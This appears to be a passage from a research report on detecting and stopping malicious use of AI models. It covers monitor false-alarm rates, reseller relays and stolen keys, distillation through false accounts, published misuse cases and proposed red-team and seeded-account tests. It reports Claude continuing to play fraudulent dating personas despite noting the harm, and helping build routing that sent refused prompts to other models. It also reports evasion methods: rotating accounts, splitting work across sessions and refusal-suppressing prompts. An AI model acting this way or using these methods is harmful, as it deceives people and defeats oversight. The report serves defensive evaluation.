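share of flags that are correct = *πr* ÷ [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

Catching every malicious account would raise the share of flagged accounts that are malicious to only 1 in 101. Flagging a tenth as many harmless accounts would raise it to about 1 in 12. If one account in 1,000 were malicious, almost half the accounts flagged by the same monitor would be malicious. The monitor might therefore work well for a common offence such as fraud and badly for a rare one such as developing biological weapons.

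The monitors tested in 2026 flag more harmless use than this example assumes. The last column below is calculated as if their published rates applied to whole accounts and one account in 100,000 were malicious.

| Monitor | Misuse caught | Harmless use flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% of accounts | 0.1% of accounts | 1 in 112 |
| TwinGate | 76% of projects | 0.2% of requests | 1 in 260 |
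| Cross-account monitor, 100 to 1 | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.47% of conversations | 1 in 2,200 |
| Checklist | 75.0% of scenarios | about 3.6% of scenarios | 1 in 4,800 |

These figures are rough, and they make TwinGate in particular look better than it is. If each harmless request has an independent 0.2% chance of being blocked, a customer who sends 100 of them has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. But ordinary customers may trigger fewer alarms than the harmless cases in these tests, because the researchers chose some of those cases to be difficult.

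### Review, privacy and customers who keep no data

A company that automatically closed every flagged account in the example would shut out 111 harmless customers for each malicious one. If staff instead spent 15 minutes reviewing each flag, they would need about 2,500 hours, or 16 people working full time for a month. A second automated check on the flagged accounts could reduce the load. If it kept 90% of the malicious accounts and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, staff would review 181 accounts, 81 of them malicious. The actual gain would be smaller because the two checks would tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a virologist's harmless account.

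The response can also match the strength of the evidence. A weak flag might justify refusing one request or asking for identification, with a ban only after a person has reviewed the record. The checklist shows that reviewer which components the account has obtained. With only a suspicion score, the reviewer would have to search for them.

Review also reduces users' privacy. Without a second check, staff in the example would read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people to find 90 malicious accounts. Comparing accounts intrudes further, because the system has to keep and analyse the requests of people nobody suspects.

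Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts and answers, so it has no earlier requests to compare a new one with. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 was aimed at these customers, including those who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. It changed nothing for consumer plans, where Anthropic already kept the data. With 30 days of records, a company can link sessions, but a slow project can last longer than that.

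Strict storage rules may also drive customers away. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that more companies are looking to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. Companies can run these models where no developer can monitor their use.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic lets enterprises hold the records themselves, while OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal.

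Such systems could link one customer's sessions without showing the developer their text. A project spread across several unrelated customers is harder to link if each customer keeps its own records. Red teams could measure the difference by running a harmless stand-in project twice, first across several sessions at one organisation and then across several organisations, and recording whether and when each run triggers a flag.

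### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own examples, raises the same problem because every example can look harmless while the whole set weakens the model's refusals. Studies cited by Brown and colleagues found that this can happen even when the customer doesn't intend it. Wang and colleagues write that a few rounds of training are generally enough to break the safeguards when an attacker has the model's files. Developers that sell fine-tuning as a hosted service keep more control, because they can screen the training examples, test the finished model before the customer may use it, and keep their usual classifiers running around it. The test is especially important because it can reveal damage that no single example would.

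## Resellers and networks of false accounts

Linking a customer's requests helps only if the developer can tell which accounts that customer uses. A customer who buys access from a reseller, also called a relay, may have no account with the developer. The customer sends each request to the relay, which forwards it under one of its own accounts and passes back the answer.

When a reseller relays requests, several controls apply to the wrong party. An identity check covers whoever opened the account. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* explains that regional limits fail because requests appear to come from wherever the relay's server is. Usage histories become unreliable because a relay can spread one customer's requests over many accounts and combine many customers' requests in one. A monitor that keeps a checklist for each account would mix parts of different customers'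 projects and might never capture a whole one.

When a ban closes one of a relay's accounts, the customer continues through another. In the example at the start of the report, a user had a 17% chance of succeeding before losing an account. If a relay replaced every closed account, the same user would eventually succeed, using about six accounts on average. The user might not notice that any had closed. A safety case that adds three days for each ban, as in the Alder example, would greatly overstate the delay for this user.

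Refusal training and safety classifiers still work when access is resold, because they act on the text of a request regardless of who sends it. Most of the protection then has to come from them.

### Authorised routes and relays

Many intermediaries are legitimate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services, and OpenRouter gives customers one account for many companies' models. According to *KeyPooling* (2026), OpenRouter handled an estimated 2% of the text that the world's language models processed in May 2026.

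In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguished such channels from what they call shadow APIs, which get around the developer's regional limits, sell access on their own credentials and don't disclose their route to the model. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. The operators of 15 gave no verifiable identity, and four of the services had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

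A service's software is little help in telling which kind it is, because 11 of the 17 ran on open-source programs that ordinary companies use to share their own accounts among staff. The distinction depends on where the accounts come from and whether the developer has agreed to the resale.

Buyers are often ordinary people. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* notes that some may not realise they are breaking the developer's terms, because the sellers' websites look professional. A Chinese user quoted in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* calls relays "the lifeline" to leading models. Harmless traffic from these buyers makes an adversary harder to detect, and a developer that closes a relay cuts off everyone who depends on it.

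### What relays charge

Much of the discussion of relay prices in July 2026 stems from one blog post, *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), which was published on June 28 and which Willison linked to on July 26. Matt Lenhard, a software engineer, had encountered constant abuse while working on a service that routed AI requests, and he traced some of it to a Chinese forum where relay operators discussed their business. He tracked the prices of 49 relays.

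In August, Lenhard published a follow-up, *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (2026), about people who buy unused credits from start-ups and resell them. The table combines his figures with ChinaTalk's.

| Offer | Price as a share of the official price |
|---|---|
| One advertised package of Claude credit | about 1.8% |
| The ten cheapest of Lenhard's 49 relays (median price at each) | 2.2% to 5.9% |
| Tokens bought through relays in China, according to ChinaTalk | about 10% |
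| Unused credits on one brokers' marketplace | 20% to 70% |

The first figure is a correction of Lenhard's post, which mistakenly describes the package as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent". At that rate, usage would cost more than the official price. The package cost 425 yuan, or about $60, for $3,333 of credit, so each dollar of usage cost less than two cents.

Sellers can charge so little because they often pay little or nothing. Lenhard lists free trials, stolen cards and reversed payments among their sources. Other sellers steal the keys that businesses use to reach AI services. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites a Google report that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Google believes that one service selling unlimited use for about $60 a month runs on stolen keys.

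Such discounts also lower the cost of finding a bypass. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would cost more than $14,200 in API fees at official prices. At the ten cheapest relays, $14,200 of usage would cost about $310 to $840, assuming they offer the model at those discounts and don't substitute another.

Lenhard's data are advertised prices, so they are better evidence of what sellers offer than of how much they sell. The claims he quotes about distillers earning millions come from an anonymous forum user. His estimate that brokers and resellers are offering "tens of millions" in credits is, as he says, rough.

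### What the buyer receives

Zhang and colleagues compared three popular shadow APIs with the official services. They used a fingerprinting method that estimates which model wrote an answer to test 24 endpoints, each of which was one model sold by one seller. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

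Some resold models gave less harmful answers than the official ones, while others had harmfulness scores nearly twice as high. A relay can cause either result by swapping in another model, even if the original developer's safeguards haven't changed. Researchers who test jailbreaks through a relay therefore can't safely attribute the success rate to the model they were billed for.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), covers 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. These relays may have overcharged or added text of their own. If they added text, the developer's classifiers would be processing input the customer didn't write.

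Substitution makes relays less useful to an adversary who needs a leading model's abilities. Buyers also face theft. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers, mostly found through Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Nine injected malicious code, and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. The paper also cites measurements of 39 resellers' endpoints, some of which shared a prompt cache, which stores recently processed text to make repeated requests cheaper. This suggests that sellers with different names use the same accounts. A developer that found the common supplier could disrupt several relays at once.

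### Kriminal.ai and Grok

Some resellers market to criminals. Kriminal.ai advertises a chatbot with no restrictions for $12.99 to $99 a month and claims that it isn't a jailbreak of another company's product. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code on Kriminal's public website lists Grok as the main engine for every chat. The code also names models from Mistral and Meta, which Kriminal reaches through OpenRouter, and Claude, which it offers for long documents. The code doesn't show how the operators get access to Claude.

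Kriminal differs from a relay that runs on stolen accounts. Its code links to the pages where SpaceXAI and OpenRouter customers top up their credit, so its operators are apparently paying customers who break the rules, and they too got access without difficulty, through an authorised route.

ThreatDown also asked the chatbot what it was, and it said it was Grok 4. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats such answers as independent corroboration. ThreatDown rightly calls them only suggestive, because the code lists only Grok 3 models. The code is much better evidence of the supplier. Neither the code nor the chatbot's answers establish how often Grok gave criminals useful help, since the only figure, "99% questions answered", comes from Kriminal's own advertising.

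ThreatDown argues that no single supplier can act on the whole operation, because each sees only its own part. But SpaceXAI is better placed than the others. Kriminal adds the same block of text to every request to suppress the model's refusals, so SpaceXAI could search its traffic for accounts that keep sending that text. Closing those accounts would interrupt the main service, at least until the operators opened new ones.

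### Distillation through false accounts

Stopping distillation depends unusually heavily on access controls, because a single request made to collect training data often looks like ordinary programming work. Refusing requests that look like this would drive away paying customers, so the developer has to work out who is sending them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One relay network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with that of unrelated customers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

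| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

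These totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ too much to give a growth rate.

Traffic per account varied widely. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of at most about 860 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through its 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Many legitimate customers send more than that, so a per-account volume limit would have stopped Alibaba long before it affected Moonshot.

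Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. One customer was an engineer whose requests contained live credentials for several large Chinese companies. In such cases, the person typing doesn't know Claude is involved, and the usage history records the activity of people who never chose to use Claude.

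Laboratories can also get training data without running accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. Anthropic infers that the relay's purpose was to collect conversations, partly because it sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. This evidence is circumstantial, but a company trying to win customers for its own models would have little reason to leave them out.

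### How Anthropic connected the accounts

In the February cases, Anthropic compared IP addresses, payment methods, request timing and request metadata. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

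Banning accounts one at a time achieved little. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all together. It can also require identification from the holders of accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Shared relays complicate attribution, because some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

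Stronger safeguards on one model moved some of the activity to other models. Zhipu first tried to distil Fable 5's hacking abilities, then gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's staff chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

Anthropic has an interest in these findings, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. It has published enough detail to make the attributions plausible, but outsiders can't check the account records. The counts also leave out undetected campaigns. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

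### The defence of distillation

One defence of these campaigns is that distillation is standard practice in the industry. Anthropic agrees in its February post that the technique is widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The disagreement is about permission. A company is free to distil its own model, but Anthropic's terms restrict the use of Claude to build competing models. Breaking a contract isn't necessarily a crime, and someone could reasonably think that such terms protect Anthropic's market position more than the public. Neither point excuses using stolen cards or false identities, or sending customers' private data to another company without telling them.

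It is uncertain how much the laboratories gained. Anthropic argued in February that the laboratories' rapid advances depend in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. It has since reported that its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the laboratories' models learned from them.

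### Testing the controls with authorised purchases

A developer could test its defences against resale by having a red team buy access to the developer's product from resellers. The red team would need written permission and a harmless task to carry out. One person outside the company's investigation team would know when and where each purchase took place, so the investigators would have no advance warning.

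The red team would make the same purchase from several relays and, for comparison, from authorised services, noting whether each seller asked for identification, a location or a purpose. It would then check that the seller delivered the advertised model, because testing a substitute would not measure the developer's safeguards. Next it would send harmless test requests that the developer had configured its classifiers to block, and compare the responses with those from the official API.

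The investigators would first try to trace the purchases without help. They would then learn the seller's name, then the approximate time, and finally a phrase that appeared in the requests. Recording the stage at which they succeeded would show how much information a real investigation needs. They would also try to recognise that one buyer had used several relays. If they traced none of 20 purchases, the share they could trace might still be as high as 14%, so a test this small would support only a rough estimate.

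The red team should record both when the developer closes an account and when the buyer loses service. If the developer closed 90% of a pool of 5,000 accounts, the relay would still have 500 and might keep serving the buyer without interruption. The red team should therefore keep sending requests for days or weeks after the first closure and note when service returns.

Public work so far covers only some of this.

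| What the test records | Done publicly | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the buyer | Lenhard contacted brokers as a possible buyer and seller | Identical purchases from many sellers, with every check recorded |
| The model delivered | Zhang and colleagues and *What the Middleman Delivers* compared relays with official APIs | Confirmation from the developer's logs |
| Upstream safeguards | Zhang and colleagues compared harmfulness scores | Test requests that the developer has agreed to block |
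| Tracing the buyer | Anthropic attributed real campaigns to companies | Tracing a purchase whose buyer is already known |
| Time to cut-off | Anthropic described Alibaba changing pools but gave no times | Timing both the closure and the loss of service |

One broker offered Lenhard $100,000 of usage a day, which gives a sense of the supply, but he was investigating the market and did not test any safeguards. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the sellers during their audit, because warning them could have changed how the services behaved. Neither project had the developer's records, which are needed to measure how well tracing works and to find out which accounts carried the requests.

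Biosecurity researchers have run a similar test on DNA-synthesis companies. In 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Each result was clear because the company either sent the DNA or didn't. An AI developer keeps receiving requests after the sale and can still detect the buyer then, so a test of its safeguards continues after the purchase goes through.

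### Legal and contractual obstacles

Legitimate routes also restrict testers. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* policy forbids customers to attempt jailbreaks without prior approval, because most developers' terms prohibit jailbreaking. Customers who break the rule risk restricted access to models, bans by the developers and the loss of their OpenRouter account. Applicants must describe the research, the models, the kinds of attack and the timetable. Approval usually takes five business days, and OpenRouter may refuse.

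The policy is understandable, since one customer's attacks could endanger OpenRouter's relationship with a developer. But OpenRouter uses the approval process to coordinate with developers and keep the tester's account from being flagged, so an approved tester may never encounter the monitoring that other customers face. To test that monitoring, a few named people at both companies would need to know about the test while everyone else enforced the rules as usual.

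Buying access from a relay may breach the developer's official terms, which forbid resale. The developer can waive its own terms, but it can't give permission on behalf of a business whose key the relay has stolen. Every test request could add to that business's bill, and the red team's payment would go to the thief. The team could reduce the harm by buying very little, stopping as soon as it found signs of a stolen key and compensating the victim, but only the police or a court could settle whether the purchase was lawful.

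The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act adds uncertainty because it prohibits access to computers without authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the act, but that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. GAO could run its undercover tests as an agency of Congress, while a university or a small company would need legal advice before doing the same.

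Relays can keep and sell whatever passes through them. The red team should therefore keep dangerous requests, working jailbreaks and confidential data out of the test, and use a separate computer with no valuable credentials on it. This limits what the red team can learn about the most serious misuse, but a harmless request is enough to find out whether the developer can trace a buyer and cut off their access.

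## Malicious users caught in practice, and what they show about the tests

A red team has to guess how a malicious customer would behave, and developers can check those guesses against the customers they have caught. Besides the distillation campaigns, Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers more than 30 cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

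### Four operations on Claude

In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, news media, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and put the stolen data into a search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected with one political movement. The campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A program rotated the keys so that the hacktivist's requests blended in with the customers' own, which made identity checks useless. Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered the campaign or whether Claude refused any of the work.

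A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing it. They hid the purpose of the software and split the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually identified the group and banned its accounts, but doesn't say how long that took. By then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

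In a biology case in May 2026, the first safeguard, a classifier, blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic investigated and traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

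Anthropic banned the platform's accounts that month, but the operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added an automated test that failed if a prompt Claude would refuse still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. Anthropic does not claim the scientists intended harm.

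A Chinese app studio used Claude to commit fraud, with instructions that read like those of a normal companion app. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps and charged users to keep chatting. It advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas and about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people over two weeks of April 2026. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character. The studio obtained and rotated its access through resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not say how long the studio had used Claude.

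### A forum seller and a team of commenters

On a Russian-language crime forum, a user called Trim went from teaching people to jailbreak Claude to marketing a hacking tool built on it. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) dates the tutorial to March 13 and the product to June 21, 100 days later. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the tutorial to March 31, which would make the gap 82 days. The tool combined Claude Opus 4.8 with GLM-5, a Chinese model, and 14 scanning programs. In the tutorial, Trim recommended posing as a legitimate security auditor, named other models to try when Claude refused, and directed readers to a reseller that sold Claude keys for $4.

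Trim wrote that the tool's instructions came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, calls the significance of such a leak "enormous". That seems exaggerated, because a system prompt reveals little about separate classifiers, and the tool ran on a different model. Maor's evidence comes from Trim's own posts, which were partly advertising. It shows what criminals try and sell, but not how well the tool worked or how many people used it.

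OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes comparable cases involving two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China and used VPNs to hide their location. One group probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. When the second group asked for a system to monitor public opinion, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data but none on collecting it.

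OpenAI banned both groups and found that most of their posts had attracted little or no attention. It doesn't say how long the groups had been active.

### Hired attackers and real ones

Red teams usually work through a list of forbidden questions, such as the ten in Anthropic's first bounty. The dating studio didn't need answers to any such questions, and the weapons group mostly needed help with programming. A test that counted forbidden answers could have given Claude a perfect score while the studio deceived thousands of people. Tests built around whole projects are more realistic. One Iranian user was building surveillance tools on free accounts. Claude refused nine of this user's ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic reports that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller sessions.

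Real users can also be far more patient than testers. GAO's investigators planned to stop after 24 working hours, and Anthropic's public challenge lasted a week. The hacktivist kept going for a month. A small group of Russian freelancers opened Claude accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but only began work on an attack drone swarm in mid-May. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. A tester who signs up and asks about weapons on the same day is probably much easier to spot. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which counts only projects that take more than two weeks, fits these users better than a short contest does.

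That safety case also assumes novices, whereas the virologists and weapons engineers already had expertise and equipment and used Claude mainly to save labour. In hacking, Claude let one person do work that once needed a team. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now stand out for how they orchestrate AI systems, and no longer for their technical skill. Companies that recruit red-teamers for their talent at jailbreaking chatbots may therefore also need people who can keep a team of AI agents working for weeks.

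Red teams already imitate false claims of authorised work fairly well, since a tester can invent a job as easily as a criminal can, but real malicious users sometimes have a more convincing cover story. One attacker, whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, a record of legitimate security work is weak evidence that the next request is legitimate. A company that gives vetted professionals looser safeguards should test its vetting with applicants who have real credentials but lie about their purpose.

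Most exercises also test one product at a time. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another company to suggest replies, and a third model for pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users may switch models between stages of their work. Each company sees only part of such an operation. Two developers could measure how much each one misses by letting one red team use both products for the same stand-in project and comparing their records.

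Many users come back after a ban, or prepare for one. A supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the return of a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted before. In summer 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam network in Cambodia and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

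Alder's developer added three days for each ban. That looks about right for the biology platform's operator, who needed days to return, but the hacktivist could switch to another stolen key immediately.

### The operations nobody reads about

All of these comparisons rely on users who were caught. Suppose 100 careless operations and 100 careful ones are running, and a company detects half of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. The careful operations then make up five of the 55 known cases, or 9%, although they are half of all cases. A red team modelled on the known cases would therefore be too easy to catch.

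Detection times have the same bias. If a company catches 50 operations after ten days on average and misses another 50 for a year, its records show an average of ten days, but the average across all 100 is more than six months.

Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI wrote about two campaigns that had almost no audience, and it chose them because they targeted American AI policy and, in one case, apparently OpenAI itself. Both companies also have some reason to prefer cases that end in a ban, though Anthropic, to its credit, admitted that the biology platform's customers kept reaching its models.

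The bias also makes an absence of detected misuse hard to interpret. None of the cases outside distillation involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models. Anthropic cites these models' strong safeguards as a reason for the absence of hacking cases. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the roughly nine months covered, and misuse that gets past the safeguards may also get past the monitoring.

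Outside tips reveal some of what a company misses. Anthropic's report covers nine influence operations, seven of which the company found itself. It learned of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic from a research group, All Eyes on Wagner, and of a Kenyan one from OpenAI. The share of operations Anthropic detects may be lower than seven in nine, because the count leaves out any that neither Anthropic nor an outsider noticed.

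In a more systematic search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives a better idea of how unusual the published biology cases are, but it covers only activity that the company could connect to those institutions.

### Planting accounts to measure detection

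To find out what share of malicious users it catches, a company needs a group whose size it already knows. It can create one with a seeded-account exercise, in which authorised testers act as malicious customers and the monitoring team isn't told which accounts are theirs. The exercise could work as follows:

1. A controller outside the monitoring team approves the testers, keeps a sealed list of their accounts and sets the limits of what they may do.
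2. The testers open accounts in several ways. Some start misusing the product on the first day. Others do ordinary work for months beforehand, as the Russian freelancers did. A business customer could volunteer a key to imitate a stolen one.
3. Each tester pursues a harmless stand-in project that the company has set its safeguards to treat as forbidden.
4. The controller records when the first forbidden request arrives, when an automated system flags it, when a person reviews the flag and when the account closes.
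5. After a ban, the tester tries to return, and the controller records whether the monitoring team connects the new account with the old one.

The monitoring team should treat every suspicious account as if it belonged to a real attacker, because staff who suspect a drill may relax. The controller therefore has to step in before the team reports a tester to the police or passes the tester's details to another company.

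The separate times in the fourth step would show whether a slow ban comes from late detection or late review, a distinction GAO's investigators couldn't make.

Small exercises leave wide uncertainty. If the company catches 14 of 20 planted accounts within a month, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate on such accounts is about 46% to 88%. The company should also report how long it took to close half of all 20 accounts. Averaging the times for only the 14 it caught would repeat the bias in the public cases.

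The result applies only to the kinds of behaviour that the testers imitate. If they copy last year's published operations, they will mostly measure how well the company has learned to catch those. Some testers should therefore invent their own approach, and the company should report their results separately.

Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's June report describes such an exercise. GAO used unannounced accounts in its tests but did not have the company's logs.

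### What a slow ban costs

A hypothetical example shows why it matters how quickly a company bans a malicious customer. If the customer sends 200 forbidden requests a day, the product answers 5% of them, and the company closes the account after three days, the customer gets 200 × 0.05 × 3 = 30 harmful answers.

With *n* replacement accounts that each last equally long, the total is

harmful answers = requests per day × share answered × days to a ban × (1 + *n*)

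The last column below uses 29 accounts in all, the number that the Bangladeshi user went through.

| Time to each ban | No replacement | 4 replacements | 28 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 day | 10 | 50 | 290 |
| 3 days | 30 | 150 | 870 |
| 30 days | 300 | 1,500 | 8,700 |

Halving the time to a ban reduces the total number of requests the product answers for a malicious user as much as halving the share it answers. A company that has spent months improving its classifier might therefore get the same benefit with less work by reviewing flags sooner.

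Recognising a returning customer also helps. Suppose the first account lasts three days, but the company knows what to look for after that and closes each of the four replacement accounts after half a day. The customer gets 50 harmful answers (30 + 4 × 5) instead of 150.

These totals matter most for long projects. If attempts were independent, a customer who needed only one dangerous answer would have a better-than-even chance of getting it within 14 requests. At this rate, that would take less than two hours, so even a ban imposed within a day would usually come too late.

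The customer can also slow down to 20 requests a day. The product then gives only one harmful answer a day, but the account may attract less attention. If it lasts 60 days instead of three, the customer gets 60 harmful answers, twice as many as before. A seeded-account exercise should therefore include both busy and slow accounts, and run long enough to catch the slow ones.
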